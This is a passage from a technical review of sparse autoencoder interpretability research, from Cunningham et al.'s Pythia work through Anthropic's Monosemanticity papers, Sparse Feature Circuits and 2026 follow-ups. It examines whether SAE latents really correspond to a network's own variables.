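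The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the network uses the latents, but like Li and Subramani's ablations, it does so only for latents as a group. PCA is also a weak baseline, and in 2024 researchers built supervised dictionaries for the same task to provide a stronger one.

The main patching comparison also left out single entries of the activation vector, which were a strong baseline in later work. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well different units isolate variables such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. On one such task in Gemma-2, swapping selected latents gave the predicted output 70% of the time, averaged across layers, compared with 82% for selected single entries. *MIB* did not test SAEs on indirect object identification.

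### A latent for some apostrophes

Cunningham and colleagues also examined individual latents. Latent 556 is active mostly on apostrophes, particularly when its activation is high, and its weaker activations include other punctuation. They contrasted it with the single entry of the activation vector that best represented apostrophes, which responded to different things at different strengths.

They ablated the latent by lowering the activation vector along its direction until the latent was no longer active. The score for the token "s" fell the most, as expected if the model uses the latent to predict the "s" in possessives and in words like "let's". The scores for about 12,000 other tokens also fell, though the paper's chart leaves out drops below 0.1. Without the sizes of those drops, it is hard to say how specific the effect was.

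This is the paper's clearest evidence that latents are both interpretable and used by the network, because the same explanation fits the latent's inputs and its effect on the output. But it is one example, found by searching for latents active on an apostrophe.

Latent 556 responds to only some apostrophes. The dictionary has separate latents for those in words like "I'll", words like "don't", and names like "O'Brien". Each kind of apostrophe helps predict a different continuation, so the model may well have a separate variable for each. It might instead have one variable for apostrophes and others for the surrounding words, with the SAE combining them. Ablating latent 556 would lower the score for "s" in either case.

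Cunningham and colleagues then traced a latent that predicts closing parentheses back through the network. On 20 passages that strongly activated it, they ablated each latent in the previous layer in turn and recorded how much the parenthesis latent's activation fell. They repeated this layer by layer to build a tree of causal links between latents. Ablating some latents changed others, which is further evidence that their directions matter to the network. But every node in the tree is a latent, so the method could not reveal whether the network uses different variables.

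### Whether beating PCA supports uniqueness

PCA gives a unique set of directions, apart from their signs and any ties in variance. If a network stores its features in superposition, it has more features than PCA has directions, so many other dictionaries should do better than PCA.

Beating PCA therefore rules out PCA's directions but doesn't show which of the many sparse dictionaries is right. Two SAEs with quite different latents could both score higher than PCA and need fewer edits. Comparing the directions learned in repeated runs would have tested uniqueness, but the Pythia paper reports no such comparison.

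An appendix to the paper gives a reason to doubt the assumption. As Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, with no sudden bend to mark a best setting. They took this as a hint that no sparse decomposition of the vectors is uniquely right, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

Before the paper, the team had compared dictionaries on a tiny transformer with 128 MLP dimensions. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), Cunningham reported that latents fell into two groups. Some had an almost exact match in a larger dictionary, while others had a best cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Huben showed in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023) that the poorly matched latents did no better than random directions. More than 90% of the latents in a dictionary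 of 256 had a close match, but fewer than 25% did in a dictionary of 4,096. The larger dictionary still had more matched latents in total, so the uniqueness claim may hold for only part of a dictionary.

Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that SAEs trained on Pythia learn to reconstruct activation vectors long before separate training runs produce similar directions. When the reconstruction error was already low, dictionaries from different random starts matched each other no better than random dictionaries. With much longer training on Pythia-410M, their agreement rose to more than four times the random level. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an SAE has settled on its final directions.

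## Anthropic's one-layer transformer, October 2023

Cunningham and colleagues worked with models of at least six layers, in which a latent's effect on the output usually passes through several later layers. A few weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer transformer, where that effect is much easier to calculate. They followed a handful of latents from the text that activates them to the tokens they help predict. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, dictionaries from two separately trained models, and dictionaries from a trained model and one with scrambled weights.

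The model has one attention block and one MLP block with 512 neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens, far more than such a small model needs, because they thought this might give it cleaner representations. They then trained SAEs on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, with sizes ranging from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the results concern an SAE with 4,096 latents.

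Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers let the encoder's weights differ from the dictionary's directions. They also revived latents that had stopped activating by pointing them at vectors the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their later analyses.

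### An agnostic position and a conjecture

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took "an agnostic position", but thought that finding similar latents in two models suggested that features exist beyond individual models.

Elsewhere in the paper they were less neutral, conjecturing that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of features, which they called "true features" in quotation marks. They expected a smaller dictionary to represent the same features with broader latents. This is a version of the uniqueness claim because it assumes that larger and larger dictionaries approach a single set of features.

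Classic dictionary-learning algorithms, such as Olshausen and Field's, search repeatedly for the best code for each vector. Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. They therefore preferred an SAE, a weaker method whose encoder computes weighted sums and applies a ReLU in a single pass, much as an MLP layer does. SAEs also scale easily to billions of vectors. An SAE is less likely to recover features that the model cannot access, but its latents can still represent quantities that the model could easily compute and yet does not use.

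Anthropic's researchers had first tried to build models without superposition, which would not need a dictionary. Even in the most extreme versions, where only one neuron could be active at a time, single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

Suppose the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training to predict tokens therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. SAEs avoid this particular problem because their training minimizes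 squared error.

### A latent for Arabic script

Latent 3450 responds to Arabic script, which is used in languages such as Arabic, Persian and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues chose it for close study, along with latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, because a simple program can recognise each kind of text. They acknowledged that these latents were easier to analyse than most.

Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

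The latent also misses some Arabic text. In five of the sampled passages, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different Arabic latent was active there. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, latent 3450 usually responds only to the second, and a third latent responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, latent 3450's activation correlated at 0.74 with the output of a program that detects Arabic script. The correlations were 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attributed the low base64 figure mostly to the detector being too broad.

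To see what the latent does, they first used the model's weights to estimate how much its direction raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Most estimates were close to zero, but those for a small separate group of tokens, mainly Arabic characters and pieces of them, were much higher. These estimates could exaggerate the latent's importance if its activations were too small to matter, or if other latents had already made Arabic tokens very unlikely.

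They therefore ablated the latent throughout a passage and ran the rest of the model. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. In the examples they examined, the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. For steering, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and fixed the latent at its highest observed value. They report that the generated text matched their interpretation of the latent.

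"Towards Monosemanticity" also checked that the SAE's Arabic-script latent was not just a single neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, and it had just one such passage. The latent's direction has entries of magnitude 0.1 or more for 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activation followed the latent's most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

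Finally, they trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and trained an SAE on it. One of this SAE's latents also responded to Arabic script, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of latent 3450.

### What an ablation can and cannot establish

SAE training uses only the activation vectors, so the loss does not reward a latent for affecting the network's output. Bricken and colleagues argued that a latent with sensible effects must therefore be connected to the layer's function in the network and cannot be just a pattern in the text. This is a good argument that the latent is not irrelevant, but it does not establish that the latent is one of the network's own variables.

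Suppose that the network uses a variable u·x, which it reads along a direction u of length one. A latent has activation c and direction d, and the cosine similarity between d and u is 0.6. Ablating the latent changes x to x − cd, so the network's reading becomes

u·(x − cd) = u·x − 0.6c

If c is 5, the reading falls by 3. Ablating a latent that points exactly along u and has an activation of 3 would lower the reading by the same amount, so the size of the effect doesn't show whether a latent's direction matches u. Steering has the same weakness, since a latent that points only partly along u can produce the same effect if its activation is set high enough.

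The test does rule out most unrelated directions. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about ±0.04 with u, so ablating it with c = 5 would change the reading by only about 0.2.

The side effects of ablation are also informative. We can write d as 0.6u + 0.8v, where v is perpendicular to u. Ablation then also removes 0.8c along v, which should disturb other predictions if the network uses v for another purpose. Ablating the Arabic latent had few such effects, which is a point in its favour. But v could also lie in dimensions that don't affect the output. The activation vector has at least 384 of these, because the 512 MLP activations reach the output only through the 128 dimensions of the residual stream. The SAE has to reconstruct these dimensions too.

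The model's simplicity also limits what it can show about whether a network uses the latents. After the MLP, the model only takes weighted sums, rescales them and turns them into probabilities, so it has no later neuron that could switch on in response to Arabic script. Apart from the rescaling, the latents' effects on the token scores are simply added together, so any other dictionary that reconstructed the same vectors would account for the output equally well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that SAEs break down the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves.

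Bricken and colleagues recognised that the directions of their latents might be slightly wrong. Latents, including the Arabic one, matched their descriptions less consistently at low activations, and the researchers noted that this could happen if a latent were "at a slight angle" to the feature they wanted.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the general problem as a confusion between features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the vectors, and features of the model, which its computations use. In the comments, one reader suggested that steering with a direction, or ablating it, was more or less enough to tell whether the model uses it. A reply asked how anyone could then distinguish a true model feature from a direction with a high cosine similarity to it, which neither steering nor ablation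 can do alone.

### The rest of the dictionary

The Arabic latent might have been unusually clear, so Bricken and colleagues also measured how easy a typical latent is to interpret. One of them scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples covered the whole range of activations, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when only its strongest activations are shown.

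The maximum score was 14, with up to three points for effects on the output that matched the description. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the scorer couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The gap is much larger than the one on Pythia, though it rests on one person's judgment of 162 latents and neurons.

Anthropic also had its model Claude describe latents and neurons and use the descriptions to predict activations on new text, which it did more accurately for latents. In a second test, Claude used each description to decide whether the latent or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is useful because it checks a description of what activates a latent against the latent's effects.

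To test the existence claim, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions. This increased the model's loss by 21% of the increase caused by setting the MLP's output to zero, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to reducing the loss. The dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

These percentages look better than they are. An appendix notes that a model without its MLP may be an especially bad baseline, which would make the recovered share an overestimate, and that a new transformer trained with a small MLP can reach similarly high percentages. A dictionary could therefore recover 79% while missing much of what distinguishes a 512-neuron layer from a much smaller one.

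Latents also recurred across the two transformers more reliably than neurons did. For each latent in the first model, Bricken and colleagues found the latent in the second with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This supports the uniqueness claim by making it less likely that the latents are accidents of one training run. But both models learned from the same text, so a latent could recur because it captures a pattern in the text that neither model uses. A median of 0.72 also leaves many latents without a close match.

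Two latents that respond to abbreviations for the journal *PLOS ONE* had a correlation of 0.98 between their activations, but a negative correlation between their effects on all possible tokens, as estimated from their weights. Both strongly promote the full stop that comes next in a citation. The negative correlation came from small effects on other tokens, which Bricken and colleagues attributed to interference from superposition. When they compared effects on the tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activations usually had similar effects.

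Neel Nanda replicated the main results on another one-layer model. More than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights. The same direction appeared in SAEs trained from different random starts. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the model, but could not interpret it. Bricken and colleagues thought that their own extremely rare latents were artefacts of SAE training. If Nanda's were too, then the same artefact can recur across training runs, and recurrence alone can't show that a direction matters to the network.

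### How one base64 latent became three

Base64 encodes computer data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that is active on all tokens in such strings. Their dictionary of 4,096 has three, and their dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues named this pattern feature splitting.

Two of the three latents are easy to describe. One activates more strongly on letters in base64 strings, and the other on digits. The third puzzled Anthropic's researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it most and found that these encoded ordinary text, unlike the strings that most activated the other two. They had not been looking for this distinction, and they took it as an example of how dictionary learning can surprise researchers.

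The latents for digits and letters both raise the scores of typical base64 tokens, but the latent for digits raises the scores of digits much less. This is probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token.

The network could make the same predictions with one variable for base64 and another for single digits, although it seems natural to conclude that it has separate variables for letters and digits in base64. Suppose the first variable adds 3 to the scores of all base64 tokens and the second subtracts 2 from the scores of digits. After a letter, letters and digits both get +3. After a digit, letters get +3 and digits get +1, which is the pattern Bricken and colleagues saw.

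An SAE would split these two variables even if the network stored them separately, because the L1 penalty is lower when combinations have their own latents, as with the red triangle. Suppose the network represents base64 with the direction b and a single digit with the direction g, where b and g are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector is then b for a letter in a base64 string and b + g for a digit. With one latent for each variable, the L1 is 1 for letters and 2 for digits. With one latent along b that is active only for letters and another along (b + g)/√2 that is active only for digits, the L1 is still 1 for letters but falls to 1.41 for digits.

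This works because the encoder can use different weights from the dictionary. For letters, the encoder's row of weights can be b − g, which gives 1 for a letter and 0 for a digit. For digits, it can be √2 × g, which gives 0 for a letter and 1.41 for a digit. These two rows point much further apart than the two dictionary directions. Bricken and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the real SAE, where the three base64 latents had similar dictionary directions but their encoder weights pointed further apart.

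The same preference follows from a more general result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), which studied the best possible solutions to the SAE's loss, without the limits of a real encoder. In such a solution, no latent is active only when another latent is active. A latent for "digit in base64" therefore can't coexist with one for base64 in general, since the first would be active only alongside the second. The loss forces this split whether or not the network makes it, so Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack broad categories with narrower ones inside them.

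Bricken and colleagues were surprised that one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A network could instead represent "the" and a context such as physics separately and combine them. They accepted that the L1 penalty might be producing the narrower latents, because using one latent is sparser than using two. But they thought the network probably did some of the splitting itself, because a dedicated variable for "the" in physics can allow more precise predictions than adding the scores for words that follow "the" to the scores for words common in physics.

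Some narrower latents have more precise effects. The general latent for "the" in mathematical writing promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But adding separate scores for "the" and for machine learning could also favour those words. To show that the network uses the narrower features itself, researchers would need cases where its predictions differ from what adding the broader scores could produce.

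The conjecture about "true features" depends on where splitting stops. Splitting might end in a definite list if each larger dictionary only divided the latents of the previous one. But Bricken and colleagues found that latents can merge as well as split, and Leask and colleagues later found latents in larger SAEs that combine several from smaller ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and found more of it when the codes were sparser, so dictionary size isn't the only setting that affects splitting.

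Dorrell also worked out that, as the dictionary grows without limit, the latents become narrower until every direction in which an activation vector occurs has its own latent. Each vector would then activate only one latent. On this analysis, an unlimited dictionary would not return a set of true features unless each vector happened to contain only one feature.

### A model with shuffled weights

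A dictionary describes the activation vectors, which depend on both the text and the network. To separate the effects of the two, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices. The shuffled model had the same individual weights but none of the structure that the original had learned in training. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activation vectors.

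Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to odd subsets of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not describe them convincingly. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

The automated scores did not support this conclusion. An appendix reports that when Claude predicted activations from its own descriptions, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Latents that respond only to a single token, such as the word "file", are very easy to describe and predict. When Bricken and colleagues left these out, the trained model's latents scored higher, and the shuffled model's scores were similar to those of polysemantic neurons. The human scores were also higher for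 the trained model, partly because they counted effects on the output. For the shuffled model, Claude predicted those effects no better than by guessing.

In a study that first appeared in January 2025, Heap and colleagues ran this kind of control on much larger models, versions of Pythia with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of their random models had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, sometimes leaving the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model) unchanged.

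They scored latents with a test called fuzzing. A language model first writes a description of a latent. A language model is then given the description and passages with certain tokens marked, and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Pythia-6.9B, the average scores for trained and random models overlapped.

In a second kind of control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The scores fell almost to chance. In the other random models, the word "record" enters as the same vector every time. Random layers transform that vector but don't erase the information about which token it came from, so an SAE can still learn a readable latent for "record".

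The average scores hide differences between individual latents. In a random version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent near the end of the network responds only to the symbol "&", and it scored a perfect 1.0. In the trained model, a latent at the same layer was active in five sampled passages, all about the company Procter & Gamble. It seems more interesting, but it scored only 0.71 because its description mentioned short fragments of words and missed what the passages had in common.

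To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as we would expect if the latents there respond to more abstract properties, but stayed lower in the random models. Some of the trained model's latents had both a wide spread and a high score. One, which scored 0.96, responded to numbers that in most examples were house numbers in European addresses.

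Heap and colleagues write that automated scores "discriminated effectively" between trained and random models in the Anthropic study, but that study's appendix reports the opposite. The two studies' results on automated scores for activations therefore largely agree. A random network can match or beat a trained one, mainly because single-token latents are easy to describe.

Bricken and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Heap and colleagues because they relied on different evidence, namely people's judgments and the latents' effects on the output. Heap and colleagues tested whether the standard automated measures are enough and found that they are not. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn no more from trained models than from random ones.

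Tests of the output are better evidence that training matters, but the shuffled model is a weak baseline for them. Its output weights are random, so no direction in its activation vectors could promote a sensible set of tokens. Passing the test shows that a latent's direction is connected to something the trained model has learned, but a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to one of the model's variables could also pass.

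## Claude 3 Sonnet and feature circuits, 2024

Anthropic's one-layer transformer had no later layers that could respond to a latent. In 2024 researchers trained SAEs on deeper models. Most of them took latents as the units to work with, using them to steer a commercial chatbot, diagram a model's computation and remove an unwanted cue from a classifier.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

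*Scaling Monosemanticity* studies Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model in the spring of 2024. It presents dictionary learning, which it carries out with SAEs, as the natural method "if one believes these hypotheses", namely that networks represent concepts as directions and store more of them than they have dimensions. The paper calls the SAE's hidden units "features" when it first describes them, before it reports any test.

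Anthropic's researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They counted a latent as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

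On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The researchers had no direct way to measure a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a substitute. Lower losses tended to come with more interpretable latents, and the loss fell predictably with more computing power, which helped them plan larger SAEs. But as the red triangle showed, a lower loss doesn't mean the latents are closer to the model's own variables.

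### The Golden Gate Bridge

The researchers first asked whether a concept is present when its latent is active. They picked four latents that looked easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (a clean match with the latent's description). Strong activations matched the descriptions well. Weaker ones were less specific. For example, the bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

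It is harder to measure whether a latent is active every time its concept comes up, and the researchers made only a basic check. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation in each. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These inputs share almost no tokens, so the latent can't just be detecting certain words, as many latents do in SAEs trained on random networks.

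To steer the model, the researchers set the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They considered such results compelling evidence that their descriptions of the latents match how the model uses them. But ordinary text never produces an activation that high, so the experiment shows how the model responds to a vector it would not normally compute. As in the one-layer transformer, a direction that only partly matched the variable the model uses could also have this effect.

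A latent for errors in computer code shows the same problem. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Setting it to three times its maximum activation made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real error. ReLU prevents any input from giving a latent a negative activation.

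Steering with another latent had a more precise effect. This latent was active on the name of a function that adds two numbers, and on a function that calls another function to do the adding, but not on one that multiplies. When the researchers set it to five times its maximum, the model gave 3, the sum, as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. A latent that only made the model write about addition would not have changed the answer to 3.

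The best evidence that the model uses the latents came from ablation, which removes only what the model has produced. The researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", ablated each active latent in turn, and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five most important latents were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers mattered most, and ablating those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

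We would expect the model to need these steps to answer each question. Ranking the latents by activation alone would not have revealed them. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the first prompt, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers called the example "somewhat cherry-picked" because on some other prompts the important latents were related only to the input or the output.

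### Boroughs without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They concluded that the model "contains many more features than we have found" and that larger SAEs might extract them.

They then searched for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more often a concept occurred in the training data, the more likely it was to have a latent. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. If this pattern holds, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

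This pattern fits poorly with the view that latents are the model's features. The dictionary's size determines which concepts get a latent, even though Claude 3 Sonnet itself stays the same. Larger dictionaries also split concepts that have a single latent in a smaller one. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

The model may have a variable for every borough, with the SAE finding only the common ones, or it may combine broader variables. In the paper's example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the model does combine broader variables, a larger SAE might still learn a latent for each borough, because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. More latents would then make the dictionary more detailed without making it more faithful to the model. According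 to the abstract, "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

### SAEs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which described an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. They used the TopK design, which keeps only the k largest activations.

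Later that year, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. These SAEs use a function called JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.9 becomes 0 but 1.1 stays 1.1. Training penalizes the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations, which avoids shrinkage.

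Gemma Scope let researchers study latents without training their own SAEs, and both 2026 studies described below used SAEs from the Gemma Scope family. SAEs that use TopK or JumpReLU are still trained to reconstruct the vector accurately and sparsely.

### Latents as nodes in a causal graph

The Kobe Bryant example covered one answer and one layer. Two months earlier, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had introduced a method for tracing an answer through every layer of Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP blocks. Each activation vector x is again the sum of a reconstruction x̂ and an error e. Marks and colleagues called their key idea "viewing SAE features as part of the model". Each node in their graph is either one latent's activation or the whole error vector, at a single token. A circuit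 consists of the nodes that most affect an answer and the connections between them.

To measure a node's effect, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first input, change one node to its value on the second, and record the change in m. Doing this separately for every node would take too long, so they estimated the effect as

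effect ≈ (slope of m as the node changes) × (value on second input − value on first input)

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all nodes, but the slope at the starting point can be misleading. Suppose a latent's activation a is 0 on the first input and 3 on the second, and m = ReLU(a − 1). Changing a from 0 to 3 raises m by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate would be zero. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 at seven of the points and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

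They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement by setting every node outside the circuit to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance from layer 2 onwards. Preserving half took about 1,500 of what the paper calls neurons. These include single entries of the residual stream, which may not be meaningful, so they are a weak baseline.

One circuit, with 86 nodes, handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause between the subject and its verb, and others promote the correct verb form. The circuit is a readable account of a grammatical rule, but it preserves only 21% of the model's performance.

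### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses using their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

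The circuit for the classifier's decisions contained 67 latents. The researchers examined the text that most activated each one and the tokens it made more or less likely. They ablated the 55 latents they judged irrelevant to the profession. One of these promotes female-associated words in biographies of women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original data. The table gives accuracy on the test data, where 50% is chance for both labels. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

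| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents ablated using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

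Ablating the chosen latents almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, and after retraining, it did about as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers had used no examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. The neuron method used such examples and still did much worse.

This is stronger evidence that the model uses a latent than a list of passages that activate it would be. Such passages can show that a latent tracks gender, but later computation might not use it. Here, the descriptions led to the prediction that, on new data, the classifier would stop depending on gender without these latents but still recognise professions. If the descriptions had been badly wrong, the researchers would probably have removed information about professions too. The ablations also stayed within the range of activations that the model produces, unlike steering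 at ten times the maximum.

However, like the earlier ablations of groups of latents, the experiment tests the 55 latents together, so it doesn't show that each latent is one of the model's variables.

### What the error node concedes

The errors in Marks and colleagues' SAEs accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Keeping the error e as a node made the graph exact, because x̂ + e always equals x. But a latent is a single number with a direction that people can try to describe, while an error node in Pythia-70M is a list of 512 numbers with no description. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that counting an error node as one node makes the comparison with neurons unfair.

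A small error can also matter a lot. Suppose x = (10, 1), the SAE returns (10, 0), and the next layer uses only the second entry. The error is about 1% of the squared length of x, but it contains everything the next layer uses.

When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely, and adding more latents to the circuit could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP blocks lowered performance less. The model therefore uses information that the latents miss, and a circuit that needs error nodes to work explains the model's behavior only partly in terms of latents. Later in 2024, other researchers studied whether this error has structure.

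However, ablating a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. The latents were therefore necessary for these answers, though not sufficient.

### Circuits for a task or for a sentence

A circuit that averages over many examples might describe few of them well. Li and Subramani examined this in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top tenth of latents by estimated effect. They then built the task's circuit from every latent that appeared in at least half of these lists.

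On average across six tasks, the latent circuit covered only 17% of an example's own list, compared with 9% for MLP neurons and more than 90% for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The latent circuits' coverage was highest for adding two-digit numbers, at 41%, and was 2% to 5% for logic problems and school science questions. Dictionaries four times as large did not make the latent circuits more consistent.

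The circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own latents reduced its accuracy more than ablating other tasks' latents did, by a difference of 28% of the original accuracy. The difference for neurons was 30%, so latents were no more task-specific. Circuits of latents were smaller, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. Li and Subramani also cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from latents. That would remove the size advantage.

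Latents could still be the right units despite low consistency, because a model might use different variables to add 47 and 63 than to add 12 and 30. But low consistency means that a list of latents for "addition" or "indirect objects" can leave out most of what matters for a given sentence. Li and Subramani also left the SAE errors unchanged during ablation, so any information about the answer in those errors was still available to the model.

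### Latents that predict errors

Researchers often look for latents that are active when a model gives a wrong answer, hoping to find the cause. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents change the answer, using two Gemma 3 models, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and SAEs from Gemma Scope 2.

The latents predicted errors better than chance. Given one wrong and one correct answer chosen at random, a classifier using latents at the end of the prompt rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a latent can predict errors because it tracks the topic, the prompt's format or the letter of the correct option, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues filtered out latents that depended heavily on these. They also looked for latents whose directions pointed towards the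 correct answer or its strongest rival, and ended up with 55 to test.

They changed one latent at a time, either setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one of three amounts. Changing the selected latents throughout the question or the answer options corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for randomly chosen active latents. However, changing the selected latents corrected 35 answers in total and made 36 right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, changing them shifted the model's preference between answers less than changing the random latents did.

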